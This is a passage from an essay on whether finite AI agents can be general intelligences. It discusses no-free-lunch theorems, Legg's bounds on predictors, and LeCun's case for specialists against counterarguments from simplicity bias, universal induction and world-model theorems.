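The bound is less strict if the agent may make mistakes. If only 90% of the answers for each goal need to be correct, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression implies that about 531 bits per goal suffice, so the same agent can manage nearly 1,900 goals. The bound also applies only to the information the agent starts with. A robot that can read instructions on the wall, or learn by trial and error, gets the missing bits from its environment, though it has to overwrite old bits once its memory is full.

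Shared structure among the goals can relax the bound much further. Suppose the goals share a common program of c bits, and each needs only s additional bits of its own. The agent can then manage (B − c)/s goals. With c = 400,000 and s = 10, a million bits cover 60,000 goals instead of 1,000. Some goals need no additional bits. For example, one short multiplication program gives the right product for every pair of numbers. In general, the agent must be about as long as the shortest program that produces the whole list of correct behaviours, which is the Kolmogorov complexity of the list. This length is close to mN bits for coin tosses, but can be far less for structured goals.

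Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, conjectures that real goals never stop requiring new information. The paper supposes that for every set of goals in a sufficiently complex environment, there is a larger set that only a larger agent can achieve. Raj measures an agent's size at the start and then allows it as much working memory as it needs. Raj also supposes that an agent can learn efficiently only if it starts with some information about the kind of goal involved, and must otherwise search blindly, as evolution does.

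To show how slow that would be, Raj assumes that an agent with human learning ability needs 400 million bits, based on the useful information in the human genome. With a billion agents alive at once, each taking up to 25 years to test, evolving such an agent from nothing would take about 170 million years. This estimate depends heavily on the blind search it is meant to illustrate, because it assumes that each generation finds 30 useful bits by trying every combination of them. Raj presents the principles as hypotheses without proving them. The counting argument supports the first principle for unrelated goals, but whether real environments keep producing such goals is an empirical question.

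### Prediction

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considered whether a short program could learn to predict every reasonably simple sequence of bits. A *predictor* here is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so his main theorems limit only the length of the program.

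No predictor learns every computable sequence, because one can always construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might first guess 0 and afterwards guess that the last bit will repeat. The sequence then starts with 1. The predictor guesses 1 next, so the second bit is 0, and continuing in this way gives 101010…. The predictor is wrong every time, even though most people would soon notice the pattern.

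The same construction works for any predictor. A program that produces the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor guesses at random, the construction can use whichever bit it is less likely to guess, and the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

Legg concluded that any predictor that learns all sequences with a complexity of up to n bits must itself be about n bits long. If it were much shorter, one could use it to construct a sequence that it would fail to learn, even though the sequence's complexity would be at most n bits.

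He also showed that slightly more than n bits are enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one that has matched the sequence so far. Some of these programs stop producing output without warning, and the predictor could wait for them forever. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that produce output forever, which takes about n bits to write down. The predictor waits until that many programs have produced the next bit and ignores the rest. For n = 1,000, the whole predictor has about 1,020 bits plus a fixed amount of code.

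Legg concluded that very powerful predictors are necessarily complex, but his theorems also show that a program that learns every sequence up to a given complexity need be hardly longer than one that learns only the hardest of them. He proved that some individual sequences with a complexity of about n are so hard that even a predictor specialized for one of them needs about n bits. A general predictor that learns every sequence up to that complexity need only be longer by an amount that grows with the logarithm of n. There may be almost 2^1,001 sequences with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits, far too many to store separately, but the predictor can instead use the data to work out which one it is dealing with.

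A general predictor can be short but slow. Legg described a short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, or about 2^(2n+2) steps in total. On a supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second, the prediction after 30 bits takes about five seconds, and the one after 50 bits takes about 160,000 years.

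Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore require a long predictor, so the lower bound on length seems to matter little for the sequences an agent is likely to meet. Computing time matters more. Legg pointed out that his argument still works if the measure of complexity includes time, because flipping each of the predictor's guesses takes almost no time. A fast predictor fails on some sequence that takes barely longer to compute than its guesses. Legg extended these limits to agents that act, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

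He also proved a limit on what mathematics can establish about predictors. If a fixed set of axioms proves only true statements, then for any large enough n, nobody can use those axioms to prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, and then print the predictor. The length of the search program is fixed apart from the number n, and writing n = 1,000,000 takes only about 20 bits. The search program would then be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the earlier theorem that such a predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits.

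Legg estimated that this limit starts at an n on the order of 1,000 for reasonable axioms and reference machines. He expected developing very general predictors to become mainly experimental at some point. The limit applies only to guarantees that cover every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that nobody could compute. Legg proved that the short predictor learns all sequences within the 2^n time limit, so mathematics can still provide broad guarantees about more realistic sequences.

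### No free lunch in search

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready studied methods that search for the best value of an unknown function. Such a method queries a point, receives the function's value there, and uses all the values so far to choose the next point. There are finitely many points and possible values, and therefore finitely many functions. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two methods perform equally well on average over all these functions after any given number of queries.

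The smallest interesting case has three points, A, B and C, each with a value of 0 or 1. There are eight possible functions, and the aim is to find a 1 in as few queries as possible:

| Values at A, B, C | Queries needed in the order A, B, C | Queries needed in the order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
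| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |

Both orders find the first 1 after one query in four cases, after two in two cases and after three in one case. The remaining case has no 1. The other four orders give the same counts. Using earlier results to choose each point doesn't help either, because until a method finds a 1, it has seen only zeros, and exactly half the functions that fit those zeros have a 1 at any given unvisited point.

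Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives a formula for the average number of queries, which is the number of points plus one, divided by the number of 1s plus one. For three points, this is 2 queries if there is a single 1, 4/3 if there are two and 1 if there are three, which agrees with the table. The paper also gives the exact condition for search methods to tie on average over a set of equally likely functions. The set must contain every function made by rearranging the values of any of its members among the points. Problems that people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

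This theorem does not depend on computing power. Wolpert and Macready count only how many different points a method has queried, not its running time, and write that their analysis "does not concern itself with the computational engine used by the search algorithm". An infinitely fast computer would need as many queries, on average, to find the 1s in the table as a person working by hand.

For each of the seven functions that contain a 1, some specialist finds it on the first query. Any generalist does so for only four of them, because it doesn't know which function it is dealing with. The robot outside two flats that look identical from the doormat has the same problem. More experience would help, since an agent that could query every point without penalty would find any 1 there was. More computation would not help, so the no-free-lunch theorem can't show that finite computation causes the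 trade-off among goals. The arguments about time and memory can show this, because more time or memory closes the gap between generalist and specialist.

Wolpert and Macready point out that even when two methods have the same average performance, one might beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a small margin on many others. In principle, then, an agent could become much better at the goals people care about while becoming only slightly worse at an enormous number of goals that nobody has.

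### No free lunch in learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, had already proved a similar result for learning from examples. A learner receives some cases with the right answers and must predict the answers for cases outside this training set. Averaged over all rules that could connect cases with answers, the number of errors on the new cases is the same for every learner.

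Wolpert applied this to *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning methods. It holds back part of the data, tests each method on that part and picks the one with the fewest errors. *Anti-cross-validation* picks the one with the most errors. Loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation gives better predictions than cross-validation for as many rules as it gives worse ones. No sensible scientist would use anti-cross-validation, so scientists must be assuming something about which rules are likely.

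The theorems assume that all problems are equally likely, but they don't imply that this is true. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems*, stresses that he used this assumption as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend it. A search method's average performance is the sum of its performance on each function, weighted by that function's probability, so a method does well if it is good at the functions that are likely to occur.

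Wolpert adds that knowing only that some functions are more likely than others is no reason to prefer any method, because all methods still perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning the probabilities. To choose between them, a designer needs to know something about *which* functions are likely.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) reply that the theorems treat learning algorithms as if data were their only input. They argue that many standard algorithms also need a model for each application, which contains the assumptions about the problem. One generic algorithm can then serve many problems, and one can justify its use relative to the model. This is a good defence of learning theory, but it only moves the specialization into the model. Someone still has to supply a suitable model for each goal, or the agent has to find one.

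### No free lunch in measures of intelligence

The universal intelligence measure gives more weight to simple environments, which prevents all agents from scoring the same. Hibbard examined what happens without this preference. He described each environment as a *finite state machine*, which has a fixed number of possible states and responds to each action by moving to a new state and producing an observation and a reward. He allowed only machines that never return to an earlier state, and he gave all machines with the same number of states equal weight and the same schedule for weighting rewards over time. Under these conditions, every agent's measured intelligence is the same and equals the average of the possible rewards.

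In the simplest case, the agent goes left or right once, and each choice brings a reward of 0 or 1. There are four possible combinations of rewards. Going left earns 1 in two of them, as does going right, so both choices earn an average of one half.

For longer interactions, Hibbard matched environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent behaves identically in all of them until it receives that reward, so each possible reward is equally common at every step. This result depends on the ban on returning to earlier states. In an environment with only one state, for example, an agent could try left first and switch to right if left gave no reward. On the second step it would earn a reward in three of the four cases instead of two.

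Hibbard's theorem requires the environments to be finite but doesn't limit the agent's computation, so even AIXI would earn the same average reward as an agent that acts at random. Very unequal weights cause a different problem. Hibbard constructed a reference machine that gives a single environment half the weight, so an agent's intelligence depends mostly on how well it does there. Leike and Hutter later relied on the same freedom to choose a reference machine when they constructed a dogmatic prior that misleads AIXI.

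Hibbard argued that his ban on repeated states is less artificial than it may seem, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the physical universe from returning to exactly the same state. People still learn from experience by recognizing that a new situation resembles earlier ones. Hibbard therefore wanted a measure with weights that let agents predict the future from the past. He proposed describing environments as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language, with numbers for actions and observations. In short programs of this kind, small changes in an agent's actions generally produce small changes in observations and rewards, so an agent can apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one.

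## The view that AI should specialize because generality is out of reach

Yann LeCun argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that no learner can be good at everything, so researchers should give up on general intelligence and build systems that become extremely good at particular tasks. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he co-founded. In February 2026 he and three colleagues made the fullest case for this view and proposed a new goal for the field, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

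### The case for specialists

LeCun's group starts by objecting to a common definition of AGI as an AI that can do everything a human can do. They argue that this isn't general, because humans can do only a small fraction of all possible tasks. A definition that covers all possible tasks would be general, but no system could meet it. Checklists of skills don't help much, since one can always add more skills. The group also considers human performance a poor measure for systems that learn by playing against themselves, because these can surpass people without imitating them.

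Others complain that "AGI" has no fixed meaning. *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, quotes an unnamed researcher who says that AGI means human-level test scores to some people, consciousness to others, and anything that gets their company valued at $10 billion to venture capitalists.

The group's main argument is that finite systems have to specialize. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun bases this on the no-free-lunch theorems. He takes them to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so there "can never be a completely general intelligence". That claim goes beyond what Wolpert and Macready proved, since their theorem doesn't specify how many tasks one system can learn and holds even with unlimited computation. The argument from finite memory supports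 LeCun better, because finite memory does limit how many unrelated goals an agent can master.

LeCun also mentions the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. It was meant to solve any problem that one could state as a search for an easily checked answer. According to LeCun, Newell and Simon didn't realize how quickly the number of candidate answers grows with the size of the problem. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the aim is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different trips, and twenty allow about 6 × 10^16.

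His group adds that planning is also intractable in the worst case, and that a specialist can avoid the worst cases by handling fewer kinds of environments and goals. For example, in 2006 researchers using Concorde, a program built only for the travelling salesman problem, found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a microchip. A generalist might also avoid the worst cases if the problems it meets have enough structure to exploit.

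Goals can also interfere with each other inside a single model. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Suppose a tiny network has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on one task and (w + 1)² on another. A specialist has zero error at w = 1 on the first task or w = −1 on the second. A network that does both has the lowest average error at w = 0, where its error is 1 on each task. Researchers call this interference *negative transfer*. A separate parameter for each task would remove the conflict but make the network twice as large. If the best values were 1 and 1.1, and there were few training examples for either task, learning them together would probably help both. LeCun's group accepts that related tasks can help each other.

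Some large models send each input to a different subset of their parameters. The group takes this as a sign that even broad systems do best by specializing internally. Its preferred example of a specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose designers focused the model, data and tests on that one problem. The group expects that an AI that also had to fold laundry would predict protein shapes less well than a specialist, unless it had a separate part for each job.

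LeCun's group argues for specialization while accepting Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to overtake methods based on human expertise. The group distinguishes knowledge of a subject from concentration on it. As computers improve, designers need to know less about proteins, for example, but a system still benefits from devoting all its capacity to them. This holds for any fixed amount of computing power, though the argument doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

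### Are people specialists?

LeCun thinks human intelligence is very specialized because evolution shaped it for survival. He told Manyika that if it weren't, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess. Computers are also far better than people at calculating logarithm tables, which people used to do for a living.

He gave two more detailed arguments in an earlier interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, part of which appears in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. In one, he imagines cutting the million or so nerve fibres that lead from each eye to the brain and reconnecting them in a random order. The brain would still receive every point of the image, but neighbouring points would end up far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons mostly connect to others nearby. LeCun is sure that even an infant with this wiring would never learn to see as well as other people.

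If each of a million neurons read all million fibres, that step alone would take 10^12 connections. With local wiring, where each neuron reads only a patch of 10 by 10 fibres, it takes 100 million. The fully connected network could learn from scrambled images as easily as from normal ones, but it would need 10,000 times as many connections. This shows how limited resources favour built-in assumptions, though the assumption here, that neighbouring points belong together, is very broad. Software could undo the scrambling by measuring which fibres tend to carry similar signals.

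LeCun also argues from the number of patterns that a visual system might have to recognize. If each fibre is either on or off, two fibres allow four inputs and 2^4 = 16 rules for assigning yes or no to each input. A million fibres allow 2^1,000,000 inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. (In the interview LeCun gave the first number for both, which understates his case.) The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules.

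The same is true of any physical machine. Nearly all the rules are as random as coin tosses, and storing one of them would take a table with about 2^1,000,000 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. The count rules out a universal intelligence, but it doesn't show that people are narrow compared with, say, a chess computer. Fridman objected at the time that this was only an argument against the word "general".

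LeCun replied that people feel general because they can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension. He compared these tasks to the motion of molecules in a gas. We perceive temperature and pressure, but the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that our brains are not built to notice. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of being general. But people discovered molecules and built instruments to study them. A learner is limited much less by a blind spot it can find and work around than by one it can never detect.

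### The exchange with Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides.

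Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared this to a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and described both brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

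The comparison with a Turing machine seems to me a weak defence of generality. A washing machine's processor could also run any program given enough memory and time, but nobody would call it intelligent. The hard part is finding the right program, and AIXItl shows how much computation a blind search for one can take. Assuming enough time and memory also ignores the limits that LeCun's argument is about. Hassabis's examples are more convincing. Evolution never selected anyone for designing aircraft, so human learning must reach well beyond the tasks that shaped it.

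Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "general". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun had already called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI. In his conversation with Manyika, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Many people would call such a machine an AGI. The two men in the quarrel also agreed about large language models. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both had said these models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

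LeCun's complaint about the term has some merit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against putting all intelligence on a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If they are right, there may be no single moment at which AI reaches "human level". But a system can be uneven and still be very broad, so unevenness is no reason to build narrow ones.

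### LeCun's statements in 2026

LeCun's later statements are mostly about how to build intelligent machines. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the industry's bet that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants to build *world models*, which predict how the world will change after an action and can therefore be used for planning. They would learn from video, sound and scientific data as well as text.

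In July Alexandre Lebrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, also rejected the term AGI and said the company doesn't chase labels. 商傳媒 reported that LeCun still considered world models, rather than larger language models, the route to human intelligence.

LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 30 November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He estimates that a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, of about three bytes each. That is 60 to 90 terabytes, close to all the text publicly available on the internet. By age four, a child has received about 115 terabytes through the optic nerve, at about 2 megabytes per second over about 16,000 waking hours.

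The sums are right, but the number of bytes doesn't measure how useful they are. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and are just as intelligent as everyone else, although they learn about the physical world through touch and hearing. Leading AI models also no longer learn only from text.

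Even if LeCun is right about text, that isn't an argument for specialists, because a system that understood both language and the physical world would be more general than one that understood only language. LeCun told Manyika that he worked on video because he believes that "if we can do video, we can do everything".

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun's group defines Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as intelligence that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. The group would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. It recommends world models and *self-supervised learning*, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data without human labels, but doesn't want the field to settle on a single architecture.

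The closest earlier definition, François Chollet's from 2019, also concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills. LeCun's group objects to Chollet calling this general intelligence and using humans as the benchmark.

An SAI may not be a specialist. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has room in its memory for only one skill. It learns to clean every morning and to recognize burglars every evening, overwriting the previous skill each time. The robot is a specialist at any given moment but a generalist over a week, and it uses the same general learning method throughout. Limited memory restricts how many skills it can have at once, so it has to spend time relearning them. An SAI could work the same way. I think most people would call a machine that can learn any important skill a general intelligence, even if its designers use another name.

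The no-free-lunch theorem is also a problem for SAI, because Wolpert's version for learners implies that no learner can be superior at adapting to everything. SAI avoids this by leaving out useless tasks, which is reasonable, but defenders of AGI can leave out the same tasks. Hassabis does something similar when he accepts specialization around the problems a system learns from. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer SAI to AGI. SAI is arguably the more ambitious goal, since matching humans at every task would not be enough.

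The group hasn't settled which tasks count as useful, though it mentions economic value and social agreement as possible criteria. The choice can change which system looks more intelligent. Suppose system A learns nine office tasks in an hour each but needs 100 hours to learn surgery, while system B needs eight hours for each of the ten tasks. If all tasks count equally, A averages 10.9 hours and B is faster. If surgery has only 1% of the weight, A averages about two hours and is much faster than B. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same difficulty, since the choice of reference machine can also change which system looks more intelligent.

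### Does it follow that we should build specialists?

Even if no agent is best at everything, a generalist may still be better to build. Someone who needs ten tasks done needs ten specialists, but the argument for specialists usually compares just one with a generalist that has the same resources. Suppose each task requires 6 units of memory of its own, and all ten also require the same 40 units of common knowledge, such as an understanding of English. Ten specialists then need 460 units, while one generalist needs 100. If the tasks had nothing in common, both options would need 60.

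The group's example is close to the best case for specialists, because proteins and laundry have little in common. Tasks such as reading contracts and reading medical records overlap much more. Specialists also look better when a user needs only one of the tasks, or when a small improvement is worth a lot, as it often is in medicine.

LeCun's group suggests building the best specialists available and combining them where necessary. The combined system then needs a coordinator to decide which specialist should handle each request and to recognize when none of them can. The coordinator has to understand a wide range of requests, though it doesn't need to know how to fold proteins. The combined system would be a generalist from the user's point of view.

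LeCun's hopes for AI in science also involve a good deal of generality. He told Manyika that researchers might train one generic model on data from many sources and then adapt it to a particular experiment. The general training would help most when the experiment has produced too little data to train a specialized model from scratch.

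## The view that a finite agent can be general because the world has structure

The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible problem equal weight, including the vast majority that look random. Many machine learning researchers reply that nobody faces those random-looking problems. In their view, the goals people care about are a small and regular part of all possible goals, so one bias, such as a preference for simple explanations, can serve most of them. A finite agent with this bias would do badly at some other goals, but this matters little because those goals almost never come up. Hassabis relied on a similar idea when he accepted that finite systems specialize in the kinds of problems they learn from.

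### How one bias can serve many goals

When all eight ways of placing 0s and 1s on the points A, B and C are equally likely, every order of search ties. Suppose now that the values never decrease from A to C. Only four functions remain:

| Values at A, B, C | Queries needed from the right (C, B, A) | Queries needed from the left (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
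| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |

On every function in the set, a search from the right finds a 1 on the first query if there is one. It matches the best specialist on each of these functions and needs no extra time or memory. It is slower on the four excluded functions, where it takes eight queries in total and a search from the left takes five. These three extra queries cancel the three saved in the table, but the search never makes them if the excluded functions never occur.

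The advantage grows with the size of the problem. There are 1,048,576 possible functions on twenty points, and only 21 of them never decrease. For 20 of those 21, a search that starts from the right finds a 1 on its first query, whereas a search in random order needs 10.5 queries on average when there is a single 1.

The example assumes that the problems are orderly and that one method can exploit the order. Whether real problems are like this is an empirical question.

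### Evidence that real problems share a structure

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased toward such data. They start by noting that a model that predicts the labels in a data set can also compress them, because one can store the model and a list of corrections instead of the labels.

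Random labels can't be compressed, and this gives a new version of the no-free-lunch theorem. A million random yes-or-no labels take up a million bits. With high probability, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can save only about 10,000 of them, so its predictions, measured in bits, are at most about 1% better than guessing. But when Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on real data, using tables from various fields and two standard collections of small photographs, the networks compressed most sets of labels far more than chance would allow.

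Different data sets could still have different kinds of structure, each needing its own specialist. To test this, the team used convolutional networks, which were designed for images and look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. They turned each row of a table into a picture with one pixel per column, for problems such as predicting airline delays or clicks on advertisements. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated, but the networks still predicted well. A mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained network can be compressed accounted for most of this performance. A bias built for images seems to contain a much broader one. However, a network can predict well without matching the best specialist for tables.

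Language models are also biased towards simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0 to 3. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the sequence's shortest formula. Some of this bias could have come from GPT-3's training text, but part must come from the design of the network, because the smaller GPT-2 also gave higher probability to repetitive sequences before training, when its parameters were still random.

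### What the evidence leaves out

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose a suitable learning method itself, although people often take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that an expert must do so for each problem. In their calculation, a program tries 100 million models on 20,000 examples held back from training and keeps the best one. With a probability of more than 99%, that model's error rate on new data from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-back examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so trying 10^16 models would take only about 1.8 times as many examples.

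The calculation shows that choosing a model automatically needs little data. It doesn't show that any of the models is good, and someone still has to train all 100 million. Goldblum and colleagues themselves call the procedure impractical.

One of their experiments has the same weakness on a smaller scale. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does better than the larger ViT on small collections of photographs but worse on a large one. The team averaged the outputs of the two networks, with a penalty for relying on ViT, and the combination did well on both, so there is no need to choose a network by the size of the data set. But the combination has to run both networks on every picture, so this generalist uses more computation than either specialist.

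A goal that is simple to describe can still take a lot of computation to achieve. In Hutter's example of the encrypted message, the decryption procedure is short but would take an ordinary computer far too long to run. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many short programs. Models that write out intermediate steps can do more computation on harder questions, which loosens this limit, but they still have to do that computation. For a finite agent to be general, the goals that matter must be simple to describe and take little computation to achieve.

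### Why past success cannot justify a bias

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026), Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland accept much of this argument but ask what "simple" is relative to. They give the example of an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. A learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict what 0 gives.

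Most people would say 0, because the output seems to equal the input. But the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, fits the data equally well and gives 9. Altogether, 19^16 functions fit, and each of the 19 possible answers is right for exactly one nineteenth of them.

Standard learning theory offers no reason for a learner to restrict itself to straight lines. The straight lines form a class of only 361 functions, but another class of the same size contains the more complicated formula. According to the theory, both classes give the same protection against *overfitting*, which means fitting the examples well and then failing on new cases.

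Ebtekar and colleagues show that past success alone does not justify a preference for simple rules, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, and another no-free-lunch theorem applies to it. They illustrate this with an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of the possible functions. Each day brings a new number, and only the creatures whose function gives that number for that day survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have the right answers for those three days. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of these survivors makes it through the fourth day, the same rate as guessing.

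Evolution therefore can't have produced a useful bias from a population with no bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the first bias came from physics. Molecules that combine at random form simple computing machines more often than complicated ones, so functions that simple circuits can compute were common from the beginning.

### Simplicity from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues favour what is *accessible* from a learner's "information vantage point", meaning all the information it can already consult, over what is simple by an absolute measure. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but it is simple for a computer with internet access, which can fetch it with a one-line command. Next year's stock prices are not simple for that computer, because it cannot look them up.

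Their ideal generalist is Solomonoff's method of prediction with access to everything at the vantage point. They measure its performance in bits of loss. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the actual next bit a probability of 1/2, and two bits if it gave it 1/4.

The generalist is a weighted average of all programs. If one program has a weight of 1/1,024, the average assigns any sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that this program assigns it. The generalist's total log loss can therefore exceed that program's by at most 10 bits, however long the data. For a specialist whose code is 10,000 bits long, the limit is about 10,000 bits.

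The main theorem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a tighter limit. Apart from a small constant, a specialist's lead can't exceed the information about the data that its code contains and the vantage point lacks. Suppose the data include 300 coin tosses, and the specialist's code happens to list the results. The specialist loses nothing on these tosses, and the generalist loses about 300 bits. If the rest of the specialist's code contains no information about the data, its lead stays at about 300 bits, even if that code is very long.

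Ebtekar and colleagues cite the paper by LeCun's group only in passing, but the theorem is in effect a reply to it. If a specialist can beat the ideal generalist only by having more information, giving the generalist access to the specialist's code removes that advantage. A second theorem implies that an engineer with the same information as the generalist can't reliably write a better specialist, because no short program creates information about unseen data. AlphaFold's advantage, for example, would consist of protein data and design choices that a generalist could look up.

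This convincingly answers the no-free-lunch argument, but not the argument from finite resources. The ideal generalist is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues set aside the trade-off between computing time and data. An approximation that tries every program needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the competing specialist's program, much as AIXItl does. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend the theorem as a target for systems with far more computation than the specialist, whereas LeCun's group compares generalists and specialists at equal resources.

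The theorem also assumes that predictors can hedge by giving probabilities. If the generalist has to answer 0 or 1, one can construct a sequence on which it is wrong every time. Either a program that always answers 0 or one that always answers 1 would be right at least half the time on that sequence, even though neither program contains any information about it. Agents often have to commit in this way. For example, a robot that gives a 60% probability to left being the correct turn still has to choose one direction.

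No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, as Legg's argument showed and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already found in 1963. A defender of Solomonoff's method can answer that people can only use computable predictors, and that the method does nearly as well as any of these. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, by that standard, people can't use Solomonoff's method either, because it isn't computable. The same difficulty seems to affect the appeal to accessibility, because the ideal generalist is not accessible to anyone.

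Ebtekar and colleagues treat their generalist as an ideal to approximate, and see preliminary signs that modern AI does so. In one study they cite, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a neural network on the output of random programs, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff's method. The training data can't fully explain the network's success on new inputs, because no-free-lunch theorems apply to that kind of generalization too. The network must have had a suitable bias before training, and researchers don't yet know how far that bias extends.

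### One world model for many goals

An agent can also use the world's structure by learning how its environment works and applying this knowledge to every goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that handles a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design.

The environments have a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and probabilities that never change. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent counts as general if it satisfies a *regret bound*, meaning that for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

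The proof derives the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner gets over a certain doorstep with probability p and will make 100 attempts. It achieves its goal if it either turns left first and then gets over at most 50 times, or turns right first and then gets over more than 50 times. If p is 0.7, a competent robot turns right. An observer then repeats the test with other numbers in place of 50. The robot switches to turning left when the number reaches around 70, so the observer can estimate p without looking inside the robot.

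The error of the best such estimate satisfies:

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt counts as two steps, reaching the doorstep and then either getting over it or failing to, and the first turn adds one more, so n is 201. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. Goals a hundred times as long would reduce that limit to about 0.005. An agent that satisfies the bound for long enough goals must have an accurate model, even if it usually fails, but an agent whose goals extend only to the next step doesn't need one.

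Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training data, their agents managed longer goals, and the models recovered from the agents' choices became more accurate. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided δ is below 1/2, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. The model an observer can recover from an agent that chooses at random is less accurate, though.

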